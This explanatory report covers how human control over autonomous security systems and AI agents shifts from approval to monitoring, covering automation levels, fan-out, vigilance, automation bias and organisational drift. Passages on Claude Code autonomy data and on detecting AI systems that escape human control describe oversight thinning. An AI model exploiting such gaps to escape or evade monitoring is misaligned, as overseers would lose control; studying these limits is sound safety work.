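# From human approval to human monitoring: how control shifts in deployed autonomous security systems

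## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

An autonomous security system is a machine that does part of the work of guarding a place without a person at the controls. Examples include patrol robots on industrial sites, border towers whose software detects and tracks people and then alerts an agent, and sentry guns, which are fixed, sensor-guided weapons that may or may not need a person to fire them. The operator of such a machine must decide what it may do without human approval. Hospitals and warehouses must make the same decision about robots that carry medicines or move shelves. These are not security systems, but changes in what their owners let them do without approval offer a useful comparison.

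The loop is the cycle in which a machine senses, decides, acts and senses again. With a human in the loop, the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene or stop it. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and no person can intervene in time.

An influential version of these terms comes from the debate about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted armed robots into those that fire only on a human command (in the loop), those that fire under an operator who can override them (on the loop), and those that fire with no human input (out of the loop). It also counted a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. On this view, the classification depends on what the supervisor can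 do, so a staffed control room is weak evidence of human control.

### A person at the fence

Suppose a patrol robot's thermal camera picks up a warm, upright shape at the back fence of a depot at two in the morning. The robot can play a recorded warning, follow the person, or call the police. A guard sits in a control room with a screen.

With the guard in the loop, the robot stops and sends him a picture with a request to play the warning. The guard recognises a delivery driver who has lost his gate card, and refuses. If the guard is out making coffee, the warning doesn't play, even if the person at the fence is a burglar.

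With the guard on the loop, the screen shows that the warning will play in fifteen seconds, and the guard can cancel it. If he is away from the screen, it plays. Those fifteen seconds are the veto window, the time a supervisor has to stop an action before the system carries it out. Some designs have no veto window, so the robot acts at once and the guard can only stop it after it has started. That is enough for a pursuit, which lasts several minutes, but not for a call to the police, which is over before anyone can stop it.

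When the guard is out of the loop, the robot warns the driver, follows him and calls the police, and the guard reads about it in the log at six. The result is the same if the guard has a cancel button but only half a second to press it.

### Where silence turns into consent

Engineers had a finer scale long before the weapons debate. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, set out ten ways of dividing a decision between a person and a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) later shortened the wording. The scale is paraphrased below, with the depot robot added.

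| Level | What the computer does | At the fence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The guard watches a raw camera feed and steers the robot |
| 2 | Lists every option | The screen lists warning, pursuit, police and no action |
| 3 | Narrows the list | The screen lists warning and police |
| 4 | Suggests one option | The screen recommends a warning, which the guard plays by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The warning plays once the guard presses "yes" |
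| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The warning plays after fifteen seconds unless the guard presses "no" |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | The warning plays and the guard gets a message |
| 8 | Acts, and reports only on request | The guard learns of the warning if he opens the log |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only what its program selects | The guard learns only of events that the software ranks as serious |
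| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | The guard learns nothing |

The dividing line is between levels 5 and 6. If the guard does nothing, that counts as refusal at level 5 and as agreement at level 6, though the camera, software and guard may be the same in both cases. The definition of level 6 has also become stricter. In 1978 the computer informed the person in plenty of time to stop the action, but the 2000 wording allows only a restricted time.

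Levels 1 to 5 are human-in-the-loop, and level 6 is human-on-the-loop if the guard has enough time to veto the action. Level 7 depends on the action, since a guard who gets a message can recall a robot from a pursuit but cannot take back a warning that has already played. At level 8 and above, the guard is out of the loop except in unusual cases.

In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), the roboticist Noel Sharkey draws the same line for weapons. His five levels separate a program whose target a human must approve from one whose target a human has "restricted time to veto". He objects to the veto on legal grounds, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody intervenes, which undermines presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. He considers the approval step unsafe too, and rejects both because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's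 output instead of checking it oneself. So the line between 5 and 6 marks a change in who has to act, but not necessarily a change in safety.

### Functions, not machines

A known weakness of the scale is that it suggests a whole machine sits at one level. Sheridan later said he was surprised by how seriously readers had taken the levels. To fix the weakness, Parasuraman and his co-authors divided the work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting.

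At the depot, the robot gathers images on its own. Its software analyses them and labels the shape a person rather than a deer, without a guard checking each frame. The decision to play a warning may need a guard's "yes", but the robot then plays it without further help. Whether a human is in the loop therefore depends on which of the robot's actions we mean. Even two decisions by the same robot may differ, since the owner may let warnings play after fifteen seconds and still require a "yes" before any call to the police.

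The division also shows that a guard "in the loop" can refuse only the cases that the earlier functions pass on to him, a limit the phrase tends to hide. If the software labels a burglar a deer, for example, the guard never receives a request.

Real machines are mixed in the same way. The US Marine Corps has chosen a robotic machine-gun mount called Bullfrog for defence against drones. It detects, identifies and tracks targets by itself, then presents them to an operator, who must approve firing, the technology news site TechSpot reported in 2026. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* calls the American Patriot missile system "one-third autonomous" because people write its targeting criteria and press a "Confirm" button, while the system selects the targets. Sharkey, however, cites Patriot as an example of the fast veto, and blames the time pressure for the loss of a British and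 an American aircraft to Patriot missiles in the Iraq war. Both descriptions can be right, since Patriot has an automatic and a semi-automatic mode. The operating mode determines which actions a system may take without approval, so a description of the system should state which mode is in use.

Which term applies also depends on the length of time considered. Phalanx, a gun that defends warships against missiles, can go from search to kill with no human input in its automatic mode, because a missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, points out that a person still switches the gun on and off. The crew is therefore out of the loop for a single shot, but not over a whole watch.

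*Precision in Words, Precision in Warfare* (Annett, Bitterman and Giordano, 2026) concludes that military documents should stop calling a platform "autonomous" and should list which of its subsystems are automatic, which are under remote control and which make decisions. Setting the level for each action is harder. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes five criteria for software security: how grave the consequences are, whether anyone can reverse them, how urgent the action is, how easily someone can verify it, and how exposed it is to an adversary. These criteria apply fairly well to the fence. A needless warning does little harm and a needless police call does more, while a burglar who knows that the software ignores deer has a reason to crawl so that it mistakes him for one.

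### One phrase, several meanings

Writers on the subject do not keep to these definitions. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop". Yet *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision to engage, which puts a human in the loop. The drone can apparently do more than its users allow, and the label describes that capability rather than the stricter practice. A label could just as easily overstate human control, and marketing material is weak evidence of what a system can do or how it is used.

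"In the loop" also has several meanings. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), trace it to an engineering requirement for a human who could halt the system, which is closer to what most people now call "on the loop". *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, defines it much more strictly, requiring human input at every stage. In machine learning, the phrase often refers to people who label training data or correct a model's output long before the system is deployed. Some legal scholars even use "the loop" interchangeably with the whole algorithmic decision process, as DiNapoli notes in *The End of the Loop* (2026).

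Regulators often use the term "human oversight", which can cover both in-the-loop and on-the-loop control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines it as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. That definition could include both a guard who must approve the system's actions and a guard who can cancel them.

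Some critics would drop these terms altogether. A contributor to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law calls the loop an unhelpful construct, arguing that meaningful human control was always about the rules and processes people set up, never about a finger on each trigger. This is a fair point about responsibility, but it gives no way to describe the real change when a depot's system no longer needs a person's approval to act and instead acts unless a person vetoes it. Whatever terms a source uses, two questions identify that change: what happens if the person does nothing, and could the person have stopped the action in time?

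### Three ways control moves

Control passes from the guard to the robot most clearly through a formal change of operating mode, which has a date and usually a named person responsible for it. For example, the site manager moves the warning from level 5 to level 6, and after that it plays unless the guard objects.

Control can also shift without a change of mode, when the guard has too little time to review each action. Suppose he has fifteen seconds to veto an action and needs ten to judge a picture. If two robots raise alerts less than five seconds apart, the later action goes ahead before he has finished reviewing it. Two robots form one pair and twelve form sixty-six, so if all the robots raise alerts independently and at the same rate, these overlaps are about sixty-six times as frequent with twelve robots as with two. The guard is still officially on the loop, but as robots are added,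 he is out of it for a growing share of events. The number of machines one person can supervise without leaving any of them waiting is called fan-out. An owner who exceeds it, or shortens the veto window, reduces the guard's control without changing the mode.

Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* after interviewing eighteen senior practitioners, most of them in software. They treat the authority an organisation grants a machine and the human oversight it provides as separate dimensions, and suggest that the danger lies in a mismatch between the two. This is a hypothesis about software rather than physical security, but it fits the twelve robots, whose authority has stayed the same while human oversight of them has shrunk.

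The last way is nominal approval, in which a person still confirms each action but lacks the time, information or authority to refuse it. The guard presses "yes" every time because the picture is too blurred to judge, or because his employer counts refusals against him. The robot still cannot act without a "yes", so it formally remains at level 5. Human Rights Watch quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours autonomous weapons, as conceding that oversight would not be effective if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp". Liu and Xu (2025) argue more broadly in *Human-controllable AI* that control requires more than the right to operate a system. People must also understand how it reaches its decisions and be able to intervene effectively, and responsibility must be traceable.

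The case of Stanislav Petrov, which Leins and Kaspersen retell, shows what a person needs to have real power to refuse. In 1983 Petrov, an officer in the Soviet air defence forces, received false alarms of a nuclear attack and judged them to be a malfunction. He had thirty minutes, he knew the limits of the warning system, and he had the power to override it. If he had lacked any one of these, his presence would have mattered much less.

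Nominal approval is hard to detect from outside. If a log shows 998 approvals in a thousand, the guard may never look, or the robot may nearly always be right. Staging false alarms would help distinguish the two. Ghanem recommends a similar test for software, in which a tester plants known faults and counts how many the checker misses. He adds that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check.

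### Drift and transition

A move towards less human control may be deliberate. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told a Senate committee that he wanted the military to go from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, according to the government technology news site FedScoop. He made the proposal in public, and legislators could question him about it. A planned and reviewed change of mode like this is a transition, whereas drift is a gradual move towards less human control that no single decision openly authorised.

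Transition and drift differ in how the change came about, not in how large it is. A depot that reviews its false alarms for a year and then lets warnings play without approval has made a transition, even though it has moved from level 5 to level 6. A depot that buys one more robot each spring has drifted if nobody asked how many screens a guard can watch, even if every purchase was properly approved. The same purchases could have been part of a transition if the depot had first tested the guard's workload and written down a limit.

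Formal changes of mode are therefore usually transitions, though a change is drift if an installer alters a default setting without telling anyone. Thinner supervision can be either. Nominal approval is nearly always drift, since few managers would formally order guards to approve requests without checking them. Evidence of it is more likely to appear in workloads, response times and refusals than in records of the robot's settings.

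## How well can one person supervise many machines?

A depot that wants to limit its guard's workload needs an estimate of how many robots he can handle. The usual starting point is a formula for fan-out, which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, build from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to put it right. (They prefer the term "interaction effort", because most of the work is thinking, which is hard to time.) The share of a person's attention that one robot takes up is the interaction time divided by the sum of the two, and fan-out is the inverse of that share:

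*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1*

Suppose each patrol robot works for nine minutes between requests, and each request takes the guard one minute. Each robot then takes up a tenth of the guard's time, so one guard can supervise ten, dealing with one while the other nine work.

Now suppose a storm brings branches down across the patrol routes, and each robot needs help after three minutes of work. Fan-out falls to 3 ÷ 1 + 1, or four. If the depot keeps all ten running, the guard still needs ten minutes to help them all, so each robot works for three minutes, waits for six and gets help for one. At any moment six of the ten are waiting. The number of robots he can manage on a quiet night is therefore a poor guide to how many he can manage during an incident.

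Olsen and Goodrich acknowledge weaknesses in the formula. Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as the robot, and an owner can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, which delays its arrival at the next obstacle but also means it covers less ground. Interaction time also varies, because a person with more robots has more to remember about each one and takes longer to pick up where they left off. A guard who distrusts a robot will also step in before it needs help.

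*Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) addresses this last problem by separating the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can. If the guard's robots can manage for nine minutes but he believes they can manage for fifteen, he will find them stuck. If he checks them every three minutes, he wastes attention that other robots need. In the study that accompanies the new model, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle, so the formula is best read as an upper limit.

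### Waiting for attention

A robot that needs help may have to wait for it, and the original formula has no term for the wait. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of drone operators, added one. People can solve only one complex problem at a time, so when two machines need help at once, one of them queues. A machine may also wait because the operator has not noticed that anything is wrong. Both delays add to the time it takes to put the machine right:

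*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

An average wait of two minutes at the depot lowers the limit from ten robots (9 ÷ 1 + 1) to four (9 ÷ 3 + 1), even though the robots are as capable as before.

To measure the waits, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against ground targets. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with thirteen. Interactions averaged 82 seconds and waits in the queue 35 seconds, but problems the operator had not noticed lasted 264 seconds on average. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could supervise in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending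 on how much help the software gave.

The smallest fall, 36%, came with the most automated version of the software, which armed and fired the drones' weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed the action within thirty seconds (level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). This automation shortened the interactions, but operators still overlooked problems elsewhere. Another version recommended schedule changes to spread out the busy periods. This backfired because operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones.

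Only three people used each version, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the exact percentages and seconds mean little outside it. The finding that inattention caused more delay than queuing is more useful, because a depot that monitors only queues of unanswered requests would miss the larger problem.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators did much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Ten robots would keep the guard busy all of the time, so at 70% he could supervise seven, before allowing for any waits. There is no standard number of machines one person can control. In the earlier simulations that Cummings and Mitchell review, one person controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles.

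### One alert in six

Fan-out deals with machines that need help. A guard also has to judge alerts, and most of these can be false even if the detector is good. Suppose a camera picks up 10,000 moving objects a day, of which 100 are people and the rest are deer, foxes and blown plastic. Its software recognises 95% of the people and mistakes 5% of everything else for a person. It misses five people and sends the guard 95 true alerts and 495 false ones, so only about one in six alerts is real.

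Most alerts are false because few of the moving objects are people. Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect detection rate would add only five true alerts and leave the 495 false ones. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would leave 99 false alerts, and about half of all alerts would then be real. At a quieter fence, with ten people a day instead of a hundred and the false alarm rate still at 5%, only about one alert in 54 would be real.

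A guard who learns that five out of six alerts are false has a reason to stop checking them, but if he dismissed them all, he would miss every intruder the system detected.

Each new camera also leaves the guard less time. The table assumes that one guard is on duty at any hour, that every camera covers the same amount of traffic and that alerts arrive evenly through the day.

| Cameras | Alerts per day | True alerts per day | Seconds available per alert |
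|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 95 | 146 |
| 5 | 2,950 | 475 | 29 |
| 10 | 5,900 | 950 | 15 |
| 20 | 11,800 | 1,900 | 7 |

If the guard needs ten seconds to judge a picture, ten cameras keep him busy for about two-thirds of his shift, which is close to the 70% mark. With fifteen, alerts arrive on average faster than he can judge them. In practice, alerts come in bursts, for instance when the wind picks up, so he would fall behind with fewer than fifteen cameras. He would then approve requests without looking, or let veto windows run out before he had reviewed the alerts.

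### Watching for rare events

A guard's alertness varies over a shift, but the table treats it as constant. During the Second World War, British airmen watching radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more and more signals as a flight went on, despite long training and every reason to concentrate. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a dial in single steps and reported the occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter published by the US National Academies, reports that their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments have found the same pattern. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

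According to the chapter, people detect fewer signals when signals are rare and when they must inspect many harmless events in between. A guard who sorts through false alerts for an occasional intruder faces both conditions. The effect of extra screens is less clear. When the psychologist Harry Jerison had people watch three displays at once, their performance declined from the first signal. Other experiments, with 6 to 36 places where a signal could appear, found little or no decline over several hours, although the watchers missed signals throughout.

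Psychologists agree that performance declines during a watch, but they still disagree about the cause. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, considers whether watchers become worse at telling targets from harmless events, become more reluctant to report what they see, or stop looking for stretches at a time. These explanations are hard to tell apart when people make few false reports, as they do in most experiments. One analysis of thirty published studies supports a version of the second explanation, in which people begin by expecting too many targets and then report fewer as they learn how rare targets are. The review argues that no single explanation is likely to fit every case and cautions that many laboratory tasks are unlike real watch duty.

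### Taking over, and taking the machine's word

A supervisor who notices a fault may then have to take over the machine's work after hours of not doing it. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this with a navigation task. People made decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's judgement, until it failed and they had to carry on alone. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Participants' understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept beforehand, and Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of understanding mainly to the change from working things out to watching passively.

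*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch et al., 2014) combined eighteen experiments and found a similar trade-off. More automation improved results when it worked and tended to reduce workload, but people did worse when it failed. This harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. At the depot, that would be the change from software that labels a shape as a person to software that also recommends a warning. The guard may therefore start to lose track of what is happening even while the robot still needs his approval for every action.

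Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make the same case about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. They start from an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when it fails. They point to experienced developers who treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Because this is a position paper and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own accounts, it supports the mechanism better than the size of the effect.

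Automation bias is a different failure, because a person may look at the right alert in time and still accept a wrong answer. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it among 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's. In most rounds they then received advice, right or wrong at random, that was described as coming from an AI system or a human analyst, and they could change their answer.

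Participants changed 23% of their answers after advice. When the advice came from AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI. Using a model, Horowitz and Kahn estimate the rate at 20% for people with the least background in AI, rising to a peak of 25% with more background and then falling to 16% for people with the most. They conclude that beginners distrust AI, that people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and that further knowledge corrects this.

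The differences are modest, and only 25 participants got full marks on both knowledge questions. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since the advice was often right, so a better measure is the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, that share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased. This supports the idea that knowledge helps people use advice well, at least among members of the public with nothing at stake.

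Professionals make such errors too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. It concludes that automation bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make crucial and even obvious errors.

### What training changes

Training works best when it builds skill at the task itself. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people practised a detection task for several hundred trials, until it took almost no effort, and then performed steadily through the whole watch. People who first practise with frequent targets also do better later, when targets are rare. Skill seems to protect against automation bias as well. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants with a perfect practice score changed 18% of their answers after advice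 from the AI, compared with over 25% for those who got every practice round wrong. The experiment did not assign participants' skill levels, however, so this correlation does not show that training caused the difference.

General instruction about AI is a less certain remedy. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed different people at a single moment, but if the curve they found also describes how one person changes over time, a short course could move a sceptical guard to the peak, where people rely on the machine most. This possibility is a reason to test guards both before and after a course.

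Telling people to concentrate does not seem to work. Mackworth found that urging his volunteers to be attentive did not help, whereas a break, an interruption or feedback on their results reduced or removed the decline. Training does not change the proportion of false alerts, which depends on the detector and on who passes the fence. A guard who learns to judge a picture in eight seconds instead of ten can handle a quarter more alerts, but if he has ten cameras, adding three more would use up the gain.

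### From approving to monitoring

The experiments measure how well people cope with a fixed arrangement. The best measurements of people moving from approval to monitoring come from software, where the AI company Anthropic can observe how customers use its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when the agent asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

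Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about ten sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one continuous stretch of the agent's work), while more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent, from checking each step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In this report's terms, these users moved from in the loop to on the loop. The Decoder, a technology news site, however, reported from the same figures that experienced users do not intervene much more often.

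The increase in interruptions among experienced users shows that they monitor the agent in some form, but it doesn't seem to show that they catch as many errors as they would by approving each step. Some increase was to be expected, because a user who approves each action can refuse one without interrupting, while a user who has switched approvals off must interrupt to stop one. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and may have been more trusting from the start.

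People who approve requests one at a time may catch few errors. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of individual requests. The company also had a research firm run a test much like the planted faults that Ghanem recommends. While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the firm replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

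Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was announcing that an automated check would replace the user's approval as the default on several of its subscription plans. The testers were also working in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% is hard to explain by low stakes alone, since the stakes were the same throughout. Users of the real product reject 39% of the plans that the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. These plans come up less often and cover more, which may be why people read them.

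Supervising a coding agent is only partly like supervising security machines. A programmer chooses the agent's task, knows roughly what the result should look like and bears the consequences, whereas a guard supervises machines that somebody else set up. The programmer also gets constant practice, since half of the agent's turns last less than about 45 seconds, while a guard may wait weeks for an intruder. Mistakes in code are also usually easier to undo than a call to the police. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through its public API, which other companies use to build on the models, were irreversible. It cautions that its findings on Claude Code may not apply in other fields.

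A guard with 590 alerts a day gets far more requests than the testers did, so the guard probably also develops the habit of giving the usual answer. The testers usually answered "yes", which risked approving a harmful command. At the fence, five alerts in six are false, so the guard would usually answer "no" and risk dismissing a real intruder.

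## Why do organisations move towards less human approval?

A depot still pays a guard who dismisses most alerts out of habit, so its owner will eventually question whether his approvals are worth the salary. Six pressures push owners towards requiring fewer approvals: staff shortages, the cost of round-the-clock monitoring, too many alerts, events that happen too fast for human approval, purchasing rules, and suppliers who earn more when each operator handles more machines. Some of these pressures lead to a formal change of operating mode, while others reduce supervision without changing the official setting.

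### From pressure to setting

Staff shortages push organisations towards less human approval. If a depot can't fill its night shift and its security robot needs approval to challenge burglars, they go unchallenged and the manager hears about each one. Letting the robot act without approval removes this visible problem, so it looks like a fix. But with nobody at the screen to monitor the robot, people are out of the loop rather than on the loop. South Korea's shortage of troops creates the same pressure at a national border.

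Cost moves organisations away from human approval more slowly. A week has 168 hours and a full-time guard works about 40, so staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 guards, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. To save money, an owner can have one control room watch two depots, then four. The mode stays the same at each step, but the guard has less time for each request. Once requests start to go unanswered, the owner also has a practical reason to drop the approval step.

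Alert overload leads to exception handling, in which people deal only with the cases the machine refers to them. If the software settles the 80% of alerts it rates as clearest, a guard with ten cameras has 73 seconds for each remaining alert instead of 15. This helps, provided the software is right about which alerts are clear. But it also means that 80% of alerts are now settled without human approval, even though the guard still decides every case that reaches his screen.

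Some events leave no time for approval. A ten-second wait for approval matters little if a thief needs a minute to cut the fence, but a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 200 metres in those ten seconds. The owner therefore has a good reason to let the system respond to drones without approval. But if one setting covers both drones and thieves, this change also removes human approval from responses to thieves, even though there is time for it.

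Purchasing rules can favour autonomy before a system is in use. If public money is available only for autonomous equipment, as under a US law on border towers, the buyer has little reason to consider a system that relies more on people. Military buyers also tend to fix detailed requirements at the start and then move in a fixed order through development, testing and use in the field, so planners define the operators' job before any operator has done it. John Hawley, a US Army engineering psychologist who has worked on air defence systems for more than 35 years, calls this sequence an "irreversible waterfall" in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

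Suppliers may have the most direct interest in reducing human approval. Suppose a security firm rents out robots for $6,000 a month each and watches them from its own control room, where keeping one post staffed costs $20,000 a month. If a guard who approves every action can handle five robots, staffing costs $4,000 per robot. If a guard who only monitors can handle twenty, it costs $1,000, which leaves $5,000 per robot, rather than $2,000, for the firm's other costs and profit. The same firm probably writes the software updates and advises the customer on settings. Unless the contract limits the number of robots per guard, the customer may not learn that the number has changed.

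A machine's usefulness can also lead organisations to reduce human approval, even without these pressures. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 14 specialists about how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. It concludes that as AI agents prove useful, operators review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and hand over authority "they never intended to give". The interviews concern software agents, and the framework built on them has not been tested against real incidents. However, safety researchers described the same kind of shift in factories, ferries and armed forces long before AI agents existed.

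### How practice moves without a decision

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries, beyond which the firm goes bankrupt, the workload becomes intolerable, or the work is no longer safe. Managers push work away from bankruptcy and workers look for ways to save effort. Both move work towards the safety boundary, even if nobody intends it. People constantly try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules, and they keep the cheaper and easier ones.

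The boundary is hard to see because dangerous work usually has several layers of defence. When one layer fails, the others prevent an accident, so nobody learns that the margin has shrunk. Whether one person's shortcut is safe also depends on shortcuts that people in other departments have taken. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, after people in different parts of a shipping company had each tried to save money or time. He argues that without the final mistake, another would probably have triggered the accident later.

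Rasmussen therefore doubts two common remedies, wider safety margins and safety campaigns. Workers tend to use up the extra margin, and a campaign works only while someone keeps it going. He prefers to show people where the boundary lies and let them practise near it. At the depot, that might mean displaying how many veto windows ran out last night before the guard had looked at the picture. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* simulated the theory on a computer and reproduced the drift he described. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but not that any particular organisation follows it.

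The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite known problems with its O-rings, the seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had repeatedly applied fixes. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that because the shuttle kept returning safely, NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

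Vaughan found no rule-breaking, despite the name. Psych Safety, a website that summarises safety research, stresses her conclusion that the launch came from conformity to the organisation's norms, which had shifted, and that nobody knowingly gambled with lives. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary for people who work on patient safety, adds that knowledge was scattered across the organisation and that staff minimised or explained away unwelcome test results.

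Scott Snook, a US Army officer turned organisational researcher, developed the idea of practical drift in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his book about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. On his account, planners write rules for a whole operation, and each unit then adapts them to its daily work. The adapted rules seem legitimate because people follow them repeatedly without incident. They do no harm while the units work separately. But when the units suddenly depend on one another, each expects the others to follow the written rules, and the operation fails.

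### Telling the theories apart

All three theories can explain almost any accident in hindsight, so they are useful only if they predict different evidence. Suppose guards at the depot must check a picture before approving a call to the police, and after two years they approve most calls within a second.

If Rasmussen is right, the checks should have become shorter as budgets fell or workloads rose, and should become longer again if the depot hires more guards. Equally hasty checks at a well-staffed depot would be evidence against his theory. Vaughan's theory applies only if people noticed a warning and accepted it. The minutes of the depot's meetings might show managers discussing one mistaken call a month, then tolerating three, then setting five as the target. Her theory would not explain the change if nobody knew about the mistakes. If Snook is right, the rulebook would still require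 a proper check, and the police would assume that a guard had checked every call. The day shift might do a proper check while the night shift did not. A rulebook rewritten to match the new practice would be evidence against practical drift.

More than one of these theories can also be true at once, since a budget cut may start a habit that success then makes normal. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for institutional drift in procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings. These would help to test Rasmussen's theory, and outsiders can get them more easily than the evidence for the other two. Testing Vaughan's theory requires access to internal discussions, and testing Snook's requires observing the night shift.

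### Patriot: an approval nobody meant to give

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the Patriot crew must authorise each launch. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the crew stops it. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of error. Patriot works in lower, more crowded air, where it is easier to mistake one object for another.

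His account, together with the more detailed Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives the following sequence.

| When | Who changed what | Why | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | The Army fielded Patriot with an automatic mode but told units not to use it | The mode was available from Safeguard and might suit some Cold War situations | Early studies had found it unsuitable against ordinary aircraft |
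| 1991 | Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles | The missiles came too fast for crews to approve each step | The Army did not act on its experience in the war, which included reports of close calls |
| 1991–2003 | The Army came to rely on automatic mode, and cut crews' training and experience | Success against Scuds had built trust; Hawley gives no reason for the cuts | Tests exposed errors in identifying targets, but reviewers missed the change in the crews' job |
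| 2003, after the Tornado | Commanders put launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode | They wanted a second look before any launch | Commanders made the change during combat |
| 2003, after the F-18 | The Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence | Two allied aircraft had been lost | The change came during combat; inquiries followed |

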